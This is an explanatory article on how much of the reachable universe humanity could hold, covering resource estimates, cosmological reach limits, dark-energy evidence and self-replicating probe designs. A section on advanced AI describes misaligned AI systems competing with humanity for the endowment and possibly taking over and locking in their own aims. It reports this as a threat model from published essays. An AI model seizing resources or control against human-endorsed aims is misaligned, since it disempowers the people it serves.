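# Capturing the cosmic endowment: how much of the universe's resources humanity could hold, and what decides the share

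## What is the cosmic endowment, and what does holding a share of it mean?

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could in principle reach and use. It is finite because nothing travels faster than light and the expansion of the universe is accelerating, so galaxies beyond a certain distance recede too fast for anything leaving Earth today to reach them. Billions of galaxies lie within that distance. People who write about the long-term future disagree about how much of the endowment humanity could hold and whether it would matter much if humanity ended up with very little.

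### Where the idea came from

The idea in its present form goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who observed in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that the energy of stars was already going unused while "our great common endowment of negentropy" ran down. Negentropy is the opposite of disorder, and in practice it means energy that can still do work. Bostrom counted only the stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and estimated that there were about 10^13. He examined how much is lost by settling them late, and concluded that a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total wellbeing they produce, should care far more about whether settlement ever happens than about when.

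Bostrom added in a footnote that the larger the region one considers, the less certain it is that no other civilisation will have reached it first. The paper also defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition covers futures in which humanity survives, perhaps in comfort, but never controls more than a small part of the available resources. Some writers now call this permanent disempowerment. Whether it counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how much the rest of the resources were worth.

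Bostrom's 2003 paper used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from delaying expansion. Later authors typically use the phrase to mean the loss if expansion fails or goes wrong, according to the reference entry *Astronomical waste* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* used the term "cosmic endowment" and widened the count to everything that probes from Earth could reach. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, reports the resulting lower bound of about 10^85 computer operations, enough to run 10^58 human lives as software. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment, then wrote *Cosmic endowment*, a short entry for the online encyclopedia Arbital. It puts the number of reachable stars at about 4 × 10^20, forty million times the number in Bostrom's supercluster.

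Yudkowsky's entry also estimates how many lives the stars could support. Solar panels around one star might power 10^42 operations per second. A human-equivalent mind needs 10^16, on the entry's rough assumption of 100 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each and 100 operations per synapse per second. That gives 10^26 minds per star, and the entry states a minimum of 10^25. If each star lasts a billion years, and a year of such a life is worth no more than one healthy human year, the endowment yields at least 10^54 of those years. Yudkowsky calls this "extreme handwaving" and doubts that 100 operations per second could faithfully simulate a synapse. The estimate also makes no allowance for rivals, because it multiplies all the reachable stars by what each could support, which in effect assumes that one well-meaning owner holds them all.

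Definitions of the term vary a little. EA Forum's *Universe's resources* treats the endowment as the stock of physical resources accessible to humanity, which is close to Arbital's count of stars. The guide to *Superintelligence* defines it as what humanity could do with the matter and energy, which mixes the amount of resources with how well they are used. Anyone asking about shares has to keep the two apart, because a civilisation could hold all the resources and use them badly.

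### Values as the holder of a share

After millions of years of settlement, most minds in a civilisation descended from ours might be neither biological nor much like present people. It is therefore better to define a share by whose aims determine how the resources are used than by how many stars have human beings around them.

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a LessWrong essay, Nesov (2025) defines "the future of humanity" roughly as the aggregate of the developments and minds that originate in modern human civilisation. It may contain few or no biological humans, and many of its minds will probably never have been human. It excludes sufficiently alien AIs, unless those within it, on reflection, properly understand them to be a good part of it. "Human-originated values" is a convenient name for the aims of present people and of the successors, biological or not, that their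 civilisation would endorse on reflection.

An AI system does not count as part of humanity here if humanity would reject its aims on reflection, even if people built it and trained it on human writing. A society of artificial minds does count if humanity would gladly recognise those minds as its heirs. It also doesn't matter who governs day to day. Nesov expects that if humanity's future persists at all, superintelligent systems will govern it, whether or not AI systems have taken over. The two cases differ in what the governing systems aim for. The discussion under the essay raises the possibility that humanity's share would be a fraction of the computing capacity throughout the settled universe rather than a territory.

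The phrase "on reflection" is difficult to apply. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill points out that a future dictator could design citizens who sincerely approve of the regime. If present approval were the test, such a world would count as a full human share, even though the dictator's aims, while human in origin, may not be aims that humanity would endorse. The test therefore has to be what people would approve of after reflecting freely, and there is no agreed way to find that out.

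The definition allows values to change. The values that Forethought thinks might persist include those that specify how they should be revised, and Forethought considers the persistence of values much more important than the survival of any particular person or regime. Descendants could hold moral views that would shock everyone alive today and still count as humanity's own, provided they reached those views in a way their civilisation would endorse.

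### The size of a share as a product

Three quantities then determine how much value humanity gets from the endowment:

**long-run value = reachable resources × share under human-originated values × value produced per unit**

In symbols, V = R × s × v. R is the size of the endowment, in stars, mass or energy. The share s lies between 0 and 1. The factor v is the average value that the holders produce from each unit, which depends on how they use it. If they fill their part of the universe with suffering, v can be negative, and a larger share is then worse than a smaller one. Bostrom assumed that future lives would be worth living, and called this a weak assumption because people commonly suppose that typical lives today are worth living.

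The share breaks down further, as s = p × c × a:

- p is the fraction of the reachable resources that settlers from Earth physically reach, given when they leave and how fast they travel.
- c is the fraction of this that other civilisations leave to them.
- a is the fraction of the remainder that AI systems with other aims leave to human-originated values.

Each fraction applies to what is left after the one before it, so no loss is counted twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that settlers reach 80% of the endowment, other civilisations leave them half of that, and AI systems leave humanity a tenth of what remains. Humanity's share is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 4%.

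Because the factors multiply, a 10% improvement in any one of them has the same effect as a 10% improvement in any other, but they differ in how far they could change. In the example, perfect spacecraft and an immediate start could raise p by at most a quarter. The fraction a could fall much further. If AI systems left humanity one star out of Arbital's 4 × 10^20, a would be less than one part in a hundred billion billion.

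Treating c and a as separate numbers makes sense only if neither depends much on the other. Nesov suggests they are separate, because a technologically mature wave of settlers from Earth would be equally capable at its borders with alien civilisations whatever humanity's position within it. The link between p and a is closer, because postponing advanced AI would put some galaxies out of reach but might greatly improve humanity's position against the AI systems that eventually came. Nesov is willing to consider waiting 1,000 years for that improvement.

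Links of this kind also matter when working with probabilities, because the average of a product is not always the product of the averages. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, humanity holds everything and uses it perfectly. In the other, it holds nothing and would have created no value with any share it held. Multiplying the average share by the average quality of use gives a quarter of the maximum value, but the true expected value is half the maximum.

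The formula leaves out any value that arises in the parts humanity does not hold. Forethought estimates a chance of around 50% that alien civilisations would eventually settle this part of the cosmos if no one from Earth did. It also gives better than even odds that another species would rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If these replacements were as good as humanity on average, preventing human extinction would be worth perhaps 75% less than a calculation that ignored them would suggest. The same correction applies to an AI takeover. The loss is the difference between the value humanity would have created with the resources and the value the AI systems create with them, so the formula measures it correctly only if the AI systems' share is worth nothing.

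It also assumes linear values, meaning that twice the resources, used equally well, are twice as good. Bostrom similarly assumed that one person's welfare should not count for less because many other happy people exist. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a later Forethought paper, considers the idea that moral value has an upper bound. If that bound were low enough, a small share might secure most of the achievable value. This assumption is tested separately later.

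### Why advanced AI might settle the division

Humanity is currently the only known claimant to the endowment. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would change this. Nesov uses the term for AI that can advance technology without limit and without essential human input. Superintelligence is more capable still, far exceeding the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. Either could be misaligned, meaning that its aims differ from those its makers or humanity would endorse. A misaligned system could compete with humanity for the endowment without bearing people any ill will. If it can use unlimited matter and energy to pursue its aims, it has a use for every star that humanity might want. Unlike an alien civilisation, it would also start from the same planet as humanity.

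A rival would matter less if the division could be revised later, but many writers expect lock-in, an event that makes a distribution of power, values or property effectively permanent. Forethought points out that defining lock-in as a state a society *cannot* leave would exclude cases where rulers could change course but never do. It prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, on which a feature of the world locks in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run falls sharply, as it does for a roulette ball when it settles in a slot. The feature may still change afterwards.

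Power and values have kept changing throughout history, as empires fell and children rejected what their parents believed. Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove the causes of much of this change. Power changes hands when rulers die, but a digital mind would not have to die. New generations bring new values, but the makers of artificial minds could choose what those minds prefer. Inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power once there was nothing important left to invent.

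The essay also describes how a dominant government could make a constitution permanent. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it, and then give the AGI authority over military and police machines. It would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single accident could destroy it, and periodically reload the original to check that the working versions had not drifted. Rival states could bind themselves to a treaty in much the same way if each could verify the other's systems. All this requires knowing how to give an AGI a chosen goal reliably. People may fail at that and AI systems later succeed, in which case the AI systems would write the permanent constitution.

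Space settlement could fix the division more simply. If a group that holds a star system can defend it against any attacker with few resources, the first allocation of star systems could last indefinitely, changing only through trades and gifts. A finders-keepers rule would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, while an auction would favour whoever was richest. Settlement might begin soon after superintelligence arrives, since Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond.

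The argument is weakest in assuming that defenders will keep the advantage. On Earth that advantage has always been temporary, as in the essay's own examples of castles and trenches, and no one yet knows which side the weapons of a mature interstellar civilisation would favour. MacAskill therefore makes a moderate overall estimate, that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the value of the future. But lock-in can happen in steps. A government secure for ten years can use that time to make itself secure for the next twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more, so the decisive moment could come well before anyone can make an arrangement permanent.

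In November 2026 forecasters still disagreed about how soon AI would surpass human experts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Later that month, Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil, interviewed by Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gave around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

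## How much of the universe can be reached from Earth?

A light-speed signal sent from Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 16.5 billion light years away. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the sphere within that distance the "affectable universe" and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies. Spacecraft travel slower than light, so they could settle only part of it. Published estimates of how many stars they could reach differ by several powers of ten, mostly because of different assumptions about speed and about what counts as a galaxy.

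Ord's figures assume ΛCDM, the standard model of cosmology, in which the density of dark energy never changes. Dark energy is the unknown component that makes the expansion of space speed up. Recent measurements have cast some doubt on the assumption that its density is constant, and if that assumption is wrong, there might be no limit on how far we could reach from Earth.

### Why a light ray can only get so far

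Cosmologists describe the expansion with a scale factor, a(t), which is the size of space at time t relative to its size today. It was close to 0 at the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago, and it equals 1 now. When it reaches 2, the gaps between distant galaxies will be twice as wide. Gravity keeps galaxies, and small groups and clusters of galaxies, from expanding. In ΛCDM, a(t) eventually grows exponentially, doubling every 12 billion years.

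Dividing an ordinary distance by the scale factor gives the comoving distance, which removes the effect of the universe's expansion. Distant galaxies keep nearly fixed comoving positions, so the problem is to find how much comoving distance a light ray can cover.

Light always passes through the space around it at one light year per year. But once the scale factor is 2, each comoving light year has stretched to two ordinary ones, and light needs two years to cross it. About 150 billion years from now the scale factor will be around 2,750, and each comoving light year will take 2,750 years. The total comoving distance that light covers is therefore

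**distance = ∫ c dt / a(t)**

where c is the speed of light. Under exponential growth, each 12-billion-year period adds half as much to the total as the period before. A sum whose terms keep halving has a finite limit, however long it runs. If space were already expanding at its eventual exponential rate, the limit would be 17.3 billion light years. The true figure is a little lower, 16.5 billion, because the expansion rate has not yet fallen to that final value.

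Ord runs the same calculation from the Big Bang and gets 62.9 billion light years, the greatest comoving distance any light ray can ever travel. A ray that set out at the Big Bang has travelled 46.4 billion light years so far and has 16.5 billion left.

### Two other spheres that people confuse with this one

The observable universe, the region from which light has had time to reach Earth, has a radius of 46.4 billion light years and contains around 400 billion galaxies by Ord's count. The affectable universe, the region that light leaving Earth today could ever reach, has a little over a third of that radius and so about 4.5% of the volume. More than 95% of observable galaxies are therefore permanently out of reach, and astronomers see them by light that left long ago. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a famous long-exposure photograph, are already beyond reach, according to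 the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), and nobody on Earth will ever see them as they are today.

Light sent from Earth can reach some galaxies that are receding faster than light when it sets out. These galaxies lie outside the Hubble volume, a sphere of radius 14.4 billion light years, and many textbooks and articles wrongly conclude that nothing sent from here could catch them. Light can catch some of them because the space between it and Earth keeps expanding, which adds to the speed at which it moves away from us. About a third of the affectable universe lies beyond the Hubble radius.

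### What slower travel costs

A craft that maintains a constant fraction f of the speed of light covers f times the comoving distance that light covers in the same time, so it can eventually reach f × 16.5 billion light years. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the number of galaxies within its reach is f³ × 20 billion. At half the speed of light, that is an eighth of the 20 billion galaxies, and at a tenth of the speed of light it is a thousandth, or 20 million.

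A probe has to accelerate repeatedly to maintain its speed, because expansion reduces the momentum of anything that coasts, in inverse proportion to the scale factor. Light loses momentum by shifting to longer wavelengths, while matter slows down relative to the galaxies it passes. When distances have doubled, a probe launched at 50% of light speed is moving at about 28%, while one launched at 99% is still moving at about 96%. The space ahead of the slower probe stretches while its speed drops, and the two effects together roughly halve its final reach. The faster probe loses less because, near light speed, a large drop in momentum causes only a small drop in speed.

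*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates the paths of self-replicating probes, which build copies of themselves at their destination, assuming they coast all the way. The table compares the probes' distances with those from Ord's rule for craft that maintain their speed. Both galaxy counts use Ord's total of 20 billion, so they differ only because of how the craft travel.

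| Launch speed | Reach at constant speed (billion light years) | Galaxies (billion) | Reach when coasting (billion light years) | Galaxies (billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light | 8.2 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| 80% of light | 13.2 | 10 | 7.6 | 2 |
| 99% of light | 16.3 | 19 | 13.3 | 11 |

Ord thinks settlers could avoid most of the coasting penalty by breaking the journey into stages and accelerating again at the start of each. Galaxies are typically only millions of light years apart, so space expands very little during one hop. Armstrong and Sandberg favour direct flights, because a zigzag course through intermediate galaxies takes longer and the most distant targets are moving out of reach in the meantime. Coasting also reduces the fuel needed to stop, because the probe loses speed on the way.

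The simple rule does not hold at very low speeds because it assumes that matter is spread evenly. That is roughly true only over distances of 300 million light years or more, and a craft needs about 2% of light speed to get that far. Below about 0.2% of light speed, it may not escape the Milky Way.

Most of the journeys would end while the universe still looked much as it does now. Within 30 billion years, settlers travelling at any constant speed in the range where the rule holds would have arrived at half of the galaxies they could ever reach, and within 100 billion years at 99% of them. Some small stars burning today will last for trillions of years.

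### Why the published counts differ

Armstrong and Sandberg themselves give 4.13 billion galaxies for probes launched at 99% of light speed, well below the 11 billion in the table. They counted only "bright" galaxies, of which they put about 170 billion in the observable universe. Ord used a density of 0.0009 galaxies per cubic million light years, from a 2016 estimate by Conselice and colleagues, which gives more than twice as many. In the nearly fivefold gap between 4 billion and 20 billion, coasting explains a factor of almost two and the difference in galaxy density a little over two. Most of the rest comes from Ord rounding 17.5 billion up to 20 billion.

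Galaxy counts are a loose measure of resources, because discovering many faint galaxies would raise the count but lower the average galaxy's size. Stars are a better unit, though estimates of their number vary even more. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* estimates that probes could reach about 6 × 10^18 stars if launched at half the speed of light and 2 × 10^20 at 99%. Dividing these by Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy counts gives roughly 50 billion stars per galaxy in both cases. Yudkowsky's 4 × 10^20 corresponds to four billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each. Ord gives a range of 10^21 to 10^23 for the whole affectable universe, with 10^22 in the middle, and adds that the average star has half the mass of the Sun.

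Estimates of about 10^18 and about 10^22 reachable stars can describe the same universe. Raising the launch speed of coasting probes from 50% to 99% of the speed of light multiplies the count by about 36. The rest of the difference comes from assumptions about whether the probes coast, how densely galaxies are packed, and how many stars each contains. Ord's range is the better estimate for fast craft that maintain their speed, and its middle value is 25 times Yudkowsky's figure.

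### Which galaxies could stay in contact

Settlers at the edge of the affectable universe could never come home or even send a message back. Nothing can return from further than 8.2 billion light years away, which is half the distance to that edge. The sphere within this limit contains around 2 billion galaxies and is the largest region in which every place can still affect every other.

The reachable region keeps shrinking, and eventually each group of galaxies will be isolated. The Milky Way belongs to the Local Group, which has about 55 galaxies held together by gravity. In roughly 150 billion years, the space between the Local Group and its nearest neighbours will be growing too fast for light to cross. Ord also cites estimates of 100 billion and 175 billion years. By then the Milky Way and its large neighbour Andromeda will have merged, and the dwarf galaxies around them will join them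 over the following few hundred billion years. A civilisation that had not left the Local Group before it became isolated would have about 55 galaxies, or about three in every billion of those now within reach.

If settlers had reached other groups of galaxies before the separation, their descendants would keep the galaxies they held. Isolation would limit how much one project or government could control, but it need not reduce the total resources in use. Ord calls the time before the separation the era of connection and the time after it the era of isolation. A war or a destructive ideology could spread between groups of galaxies only in the era of connection, but in the era of isolation nobody outside a group could correct a settlement within it that had gone wrong.

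A civilisation could try to gather more matter in one place before the expansion of the universe separates it. *Life Versus Dark Energy* (Hooper, 2018) calculates how far this could go. Settlers would spread outwards at up to 10% of light speed and surround each suitable star with a Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors that capture much of its light. They would then use the star's energy to push it home. If all the energy went into motion, a star like the Sun would reach 1.2% of light speed after a billion years. Stars much heavier than the Sun would burn out on the way, and those below about a fifth of its mass would be too faint to outrun the expansion.

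On these assumptions, the settlers could collect stars from up to about 200 million light years away. Thirty billion years from now, the Local Group would have several thousand times as much starlight as it otherwise would. Yet the region they drew on would make up only about two millionths of the affectable universe's volume. Gathering stars would be a large gain for a civilisation that wants everything in one place, but it would provide far less than using resources where they already are.

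Hooper's proposal to move stars is weakest on the engineering. Mirrors that only reflected the Sun's light in one direction would give it less than a hundredth of Hooper's speed over a billion years. Going faster would mean expelling some of the star's mass as propellant, and Hooper leaves the method to the civilisation concerned. *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future* (2018) objects that no known technology moves stars, that Sun-like stars last only about ten billion years, and that smaller ones lack the power for long journeys. The objection about lifetimes is partly met by the lightest stars Hooper considers useful, since the formula in Hooper's paper gives a star with a fifth of the Sun's mass more than 500 billion years. The rival proposal is to move people instead, into a rich cluster such as Virgo, which has around 1,000 galaxies that gravity will hold together anyway. They could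 move from star to star there for up to ten trillion years.

### If dark energy is not constant

Ord sorts the alternatives to ΛCDM by w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. A constant density corresponds to w = −1. If w lies between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates and only a finite number of galaxies are within reach. If w is above −1/3, the acceleration stops and a light ray can pass any number of galaxies, given enough time. If w stays below −1, the expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms, which limits how long any civilisation can last.

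The strongest evidence that w changes comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey in Arizona that has recorded the spectra of 47 million galaxies and quasars. Sound waves in the early universe left a characteristic spacing in the way galaxies cluster, and DESI uses that spacing as a ruler to measure how fast space expanded at different times. Physicists state the strength of such evidence in σ, the size of a discrepancy relative to the expected random error, and normally require 5σ before announcing a discovery. *DESI DR2 Results II* (2025) found only 1.7σ evidence for changing dark energy in the galaxy data alone, and 3.1σ when those data were combined with the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe.

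*ΛCDM in a courtroom* (Lahav and Shah, 2026) reports that adding exploding stars from another project, the Dark Energy Survey, later took the figure to 4.2σ, and that better calibration of those supernovae then lowered it to between 3.2σ and 3.4σ. Lahav and Shah consider 3.2σ equivalent to odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of a changing density. Neutrino masses provide another, indirect argument against a constant density. Under ΛCDM, the cosmological data imply that the three kinds of neutrino together weigh less than 0.048 electronvolts, but laboratory experiments require at least 0.058.

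For ΛCDM to be correct, one of the three kinds of data must contain an undiscovered error and the other two must reflect a statistical fluke. In its favour, the average value of w over cosmic history is very close to −1, as a cosmological constant predicts. If w has changed over time, that average is a coincidence, and w must once have been below −1, which the simplest physical theories of dark energy do not allow. Lahav and Shah conclude with the Scottish verdict "Not Proven".

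Other work from 2026 fits that verdict. *Supernovae Unite* (Tucker 2026) combined two large supernova samples and found a preference of 2.5σ or 3.1σ, depending on the statistical method. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), from the South Pole Telescope, reports that two of the three main supernova samples now give less than 3σ. But *Stable cosmology under flexible covariances* (Kolonia, Li and colleagues 2026) concluded that misjudged error estimates of the kind it tested could not be producing the effect. Some cosmologists are surer than Lahav and Shah. The Edinburgh astrophysicist Catherine Heymans, quoted in *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling 2026), is "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected.

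The size of the endowment depends more on how w changes in the future than on its present value. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026), which combines the full Dark Energy Survey with DESI and the microwave background, puts today's value at about −0.82. If w stayed there, the reachable region would still be finite. But in the best-fitting models, w is rising. Lahav and Shah extend this trend forwards and find that in about 6 billion years the pull of matter again exceeds the push of dark energy, after which the rate of expansion declines towards zero.

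The limit of 16.5 billion light years would then disappear. With the round numbers in Lahav and Shah's illustration, light leaving Earth today would cover about 25 billion comoving light years in its first 60 billion years and more than 100 billion in its first trillion. Progress would slow because the distance covered would grow only with the cube root of time, so going twice as far would take eight times as long. Ord points out that the extra reach might be worth less than it appears, because most matter may have decayed before travellers arrived, and in a large enough universe they would eventually meet other civilisations on every side.

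The forecast is much less certain than the measurement. The usual formula assumes that w changes linearly with the scale factor, and cosmologists chose it because it summarises past data conveniently. No observation so far tests whether the linear change will continue. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, 2026) fits a different model, in which dark energy comes from a field that is losing energy, and finds a 93.8% probability that the field ends up with negative energy. This would eventually halt the expansion and make the universe collapse. The percentage holds only if the model and its starting assumptions are right. Lahav and Shah find that the data do not favour the collapsing models they consider.

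The limit would also disappear if the acceleration were a measurement error, which Ord considers possible. Some researchers have argued that supernova measurements are misleading because the stars that produce supernovae have changed over cosmic time. According to Lahav and Shah, detailed analyses do not support this argument. In June 2026, *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea 2026) reported that astronomers were relieved that the acceleration had held up.

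The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile should do the most to settle whether dark energy changes. With follow-up from other telescopes, it will observe about a hundred times as many supernovae as astronomers have so far. Lahav and Shah think three years of its observations would probably be enough to detect a change at 5σ if the best estimates of w stay roughly where they are, which they call "a big if".

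## What would it take to settle the reachable universe, and how much life could it support?

Armstrong and Sandberg calculated in 2013 that a Dyson swarm around the Sun could gather enough energy in about six hours to launch probes at every galaxy reachable at 80% of light speed. Their plan depends much more on whether a machine weighing about 30 grams could rebuild an industry after a flight of millions of years than on energy.

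The number of lives those galaxies could support is far less certain than the resources needed to reach them. Bostrom's two best-known estimates, 10^35 and 10^58, differ by a factor of 10^23 because the lower one is for biological people and the higher one is for minds running on computers.

### The replicator

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does. Bacteria copy themselves and brains think, so engineers should one day be able to make self-copying machines and artificial intelligence, perhaps by modifying living cells. They also assume that machines can take over any task people can perform, including building more machines. A job as large as dismantling a planet would then need only time, energy and a first set of equipment.

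The probe has to deliver a replicator, which lands on an asteroid or planet and builds everything else from local material. Its instructions would weigh very little. At DNA's storage density, three grams could hold all the data people had accumulated by about 2010. For the machinery, Armstrong and Sandberg use seeds as a comparison. An acorn can weigh as little as a gram, and it grows into a large solar-powered structure that produces more acorns. They settle on 30 grams for the whole replicator, including its AI and manipulator arms.

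That number is a judgement, and Armstrong and Sandberg also give a cautious upper bound of 500 tons, which is 17 million times larger. The bound is based on a self-replicating probe designed by the engineer Robert Freitas in 1980, which would have needed 500 years to copy itself. Growing from an acorn is also easier than building a replicator, since an acorn has soil, air and water and doesn't need to refine metal or build a launcher. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that a replicator would have tools that no plant has, such as lasers and a detailed knowledge of chemistry.

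### Stopping at the other end

A launcher near the Sun can give a probe its speed, but the probe has to carry whatever it needs to stop. Armstrong and Sandberg assume ordinary rockets and work out the fuel from the relativistic rocket equation:

**Δv = c × tanh[(u/c) × ln(m₀/m₁)]**

Here Δv is the speed the probe must lose, c is the speed of light, u is the effective speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the mass before braking and m₁ is the mass left afterwards. The mass needed before braking rises exponentially as the exhaust gets slower. Exhaust speed depends on η, the fraction of the fuel's mass that the engine converts into energy, through u/c = √(2η − η²). Antimatter converts much of its mass, fusion less than half a percent, and fission less than a tenth of a percent.

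These are the starting masses needed to bring a 30-gram replicator to rest:

| Engine | Exhaust speed (% of light) | From 50% of light speed | From 80% | From 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antimatter | 57 | 79 g | 208 g | 3.2 kg |
| Fusion | 8.4 | 20 kg | 13.6 tons | 1.3 billion tons |
| Fission | 4.0 | 31 tons | 32 million tons | more than Jupiter |

Armstrong and Sandberg pick one workable combination for each engine and round up, which gives a 5 kg antimatter probe for 99% of light speed, a 15-ton fusion probe for 80% and a 35-ton fission probe for 50%.

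The fission probe uses the most familiar physics, but its engine has to extract 90% of the energy that fission could theoretically release. Armstrong and Sandberg admit that this may be their least conservative assumption, and say that current reactor designs could manage a little over 50%. At 50%, their equations raise the probe's mass from about 35 tons to 3,500 tons, although the whole launch would still take only two days of the swarm's energy output.

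Fuel also decays. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 704 million years, which hardly matters on a trip to Andromeda. But half of the galaxies within reach of the fission probe are more than 3 billion light years away, and less than 1% of its uranium would remain when it arrived. The probe could instead carry longer-lived uranium-238 and turn it into plutonium on arrival, but this would require more machinery. The fusion design burns tritium, which has a half-life of only 12 years but decays into helium-3, also a good fusion fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg include the energy needed to make the antimatter probe's fuel, but they give no method of storing the antimatter for billions of years.

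They also leave out several things that would help. A magnetic sail could brake against the target galaxy's magnetic field without fuel, and the expansion of the universe would slow a coasting probe. For the most distant galaxies, they suggest 1 kg probes with almost no rocket.

### Surviving the flight

At 99% of light speed, a dust grain weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with the energy of a hand grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive anything up to that and is lost if it meets anything larger. The number of probes to launch so that one can be expected to arrive is

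**R = exp(d × A × ρ)**

where d is the distance, A is the area the probe presents to the dust, and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. For the farthest galaxies and a probe with a cross-section of one square centimetre, R comes to 31, which they round up to 40. Two probes per galaxy are enough at the lower speeds, because a grain has to be bigger to do the same damage and the distances are shorter.

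Because the formula is exponential, small errors in the dust estimate can change R greatly. With ten times as much dust, R for the farthest galaxies would rise from 31 to more than 700 trillion. Armstrong and Sandberg warn that even leaving the Local Group would then become difficult. But their formula implies that 31 probes would still be enough for a galaxy 1.3 billion light years away, since ten times the dust over a tenth of the distance gives the same result. A sphere of that radius has only a thousandth of the volume of one that extends to the farthest galaxies.

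A cross-section of one square centimetre is harder to believe for the heavier probes. At that width, 5 kg of metal makes a rod a few metres long, but 35 tons of solid uranium would make a needle 18 km long. A shorter, fatter probe would meet far more dust and would need a shield. Armstrong and Sandberg mention that a light screen flying ahead could ionise incoming particles and a magnetic field behind it could deflect them, but they do not include this in their design.

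Nobody knows whether a machine can last long enough to reach another galaxy. Andromeda is 2.5 million light years away, so a probe at half the speed of light would take 5 million years. The two Voyager spacecraft have been flying for about fifty years. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a probe able to lie inert between stars could probably do the same between galaxies, since the journey differs only in length. But in their dust calculation, the probe repairs its own minor damage, and a machine that repairs itself needs power and working parts throughout the flight.

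### Taking Mercury apart

The launch energy would come from a Dyson swarm built from Mercury. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would make a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. Mirrors can be much thinner than that, so Mercury has plenty of material.

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for dismantling Mercury starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. A tenth of the power goes to launching rock into space, and the rest goes to processing or is lost. Turning the rock into new solar collectors takes five years. These beam more power back to Mercury, so more rock can be launched. Dismantling the whole planet takes 31 years, and because the growth compounds, most of the mass leaves in the last four.

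Waste heat is a problem for this schedule. Removing all of Mercury against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, and the project would use ten times as much if only a tenth of its power went into lifting. If most of the rest turned into heat on the planet during those four years, the surface would have to be hotter than the Sun's to radiate it away. Keeping the surface near 1,000 kelvin (about 700 °C) would stretch the work to roughly 100,000 years, unless the builders added huge radiators or did most of the processing in space. This delay would be very short compared with the billions of years of travel that follow, but the plan would no longer fit within a human lifetime. The only heat problem Armstrong and Sandberg mention is cooling the core.

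Once the swarm was finished, fixed launchers such as electromagnetic guns or lasers would send off the probes. Armstrong and Sandberg do not design a launcher. They assume that the swarm delivers a third of the Sun's output as useful power and that the launcher transfers half of that power to the probes.

| Probe | Number launched | Time with a 30-gram replicator | Time with a 500-ton replicator |
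|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 50% of light speed | 231 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion, 80% | 1.5 billion | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter, 99% | 165 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The famous six hours is therefore the time for the slowest of the three launches with the small replicator. The times for the large one are based only on energy. A fission rocket that could stop a 500-ton replicator would weigh nearly 600 million tons, and the whole fleet would need about 40,000 times as much uranium as Armstrong and Sandberg estimate Mercury contains. If replicators have to be that heavy, fission is ruled out, and settlers would need fusion, antimatter or a way to brake without rockets.

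Each probe that arrives would build its own swarm and then send smaller, slower probes to all the stars in its galaxy. Two or three generations of replicators could reach nearly every star. Aiming at clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there could reduce the initial energy needed by another factor of 100 to 1,000. The margin is wide enough that quite large errors in the energy budget would not change the conclusion. But the plan would fail, however much energy was available, if the replicators could not survive the trip or start an industry from bare rock.

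### Turning stars into lives

Bostrom explains the assumptions behind the estimates of how many lives could be supported in a passage of *Superintelligence*, which also appears on LessWrong as *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*. For biological people, he starts with about 10^20 reachable stars. He assumes that one in ten has a planet that is habitable or could be made habitable, that each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years, and that a life lasts a century. That gives 10^16 lives per planet and 10^35 in total.

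The assumption of a billion people per planet is very low. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, notes that nearly all published estimates of how many people Earth alone could support are above four billion. People could also live in rotating habitats in space, where energy would be the limit. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much power as Earth receives. Scaling up from 11 billion people on Earth, Newberry concludes that the Solar System could support 2 × 10^19 people at a time, or about 10^27 lives over 2.5 billion years. Giving each of Bostrom's inhabited systems a population of that size, and changing nothing else, would raise his estimate from 10^35 lives to around 10^45.

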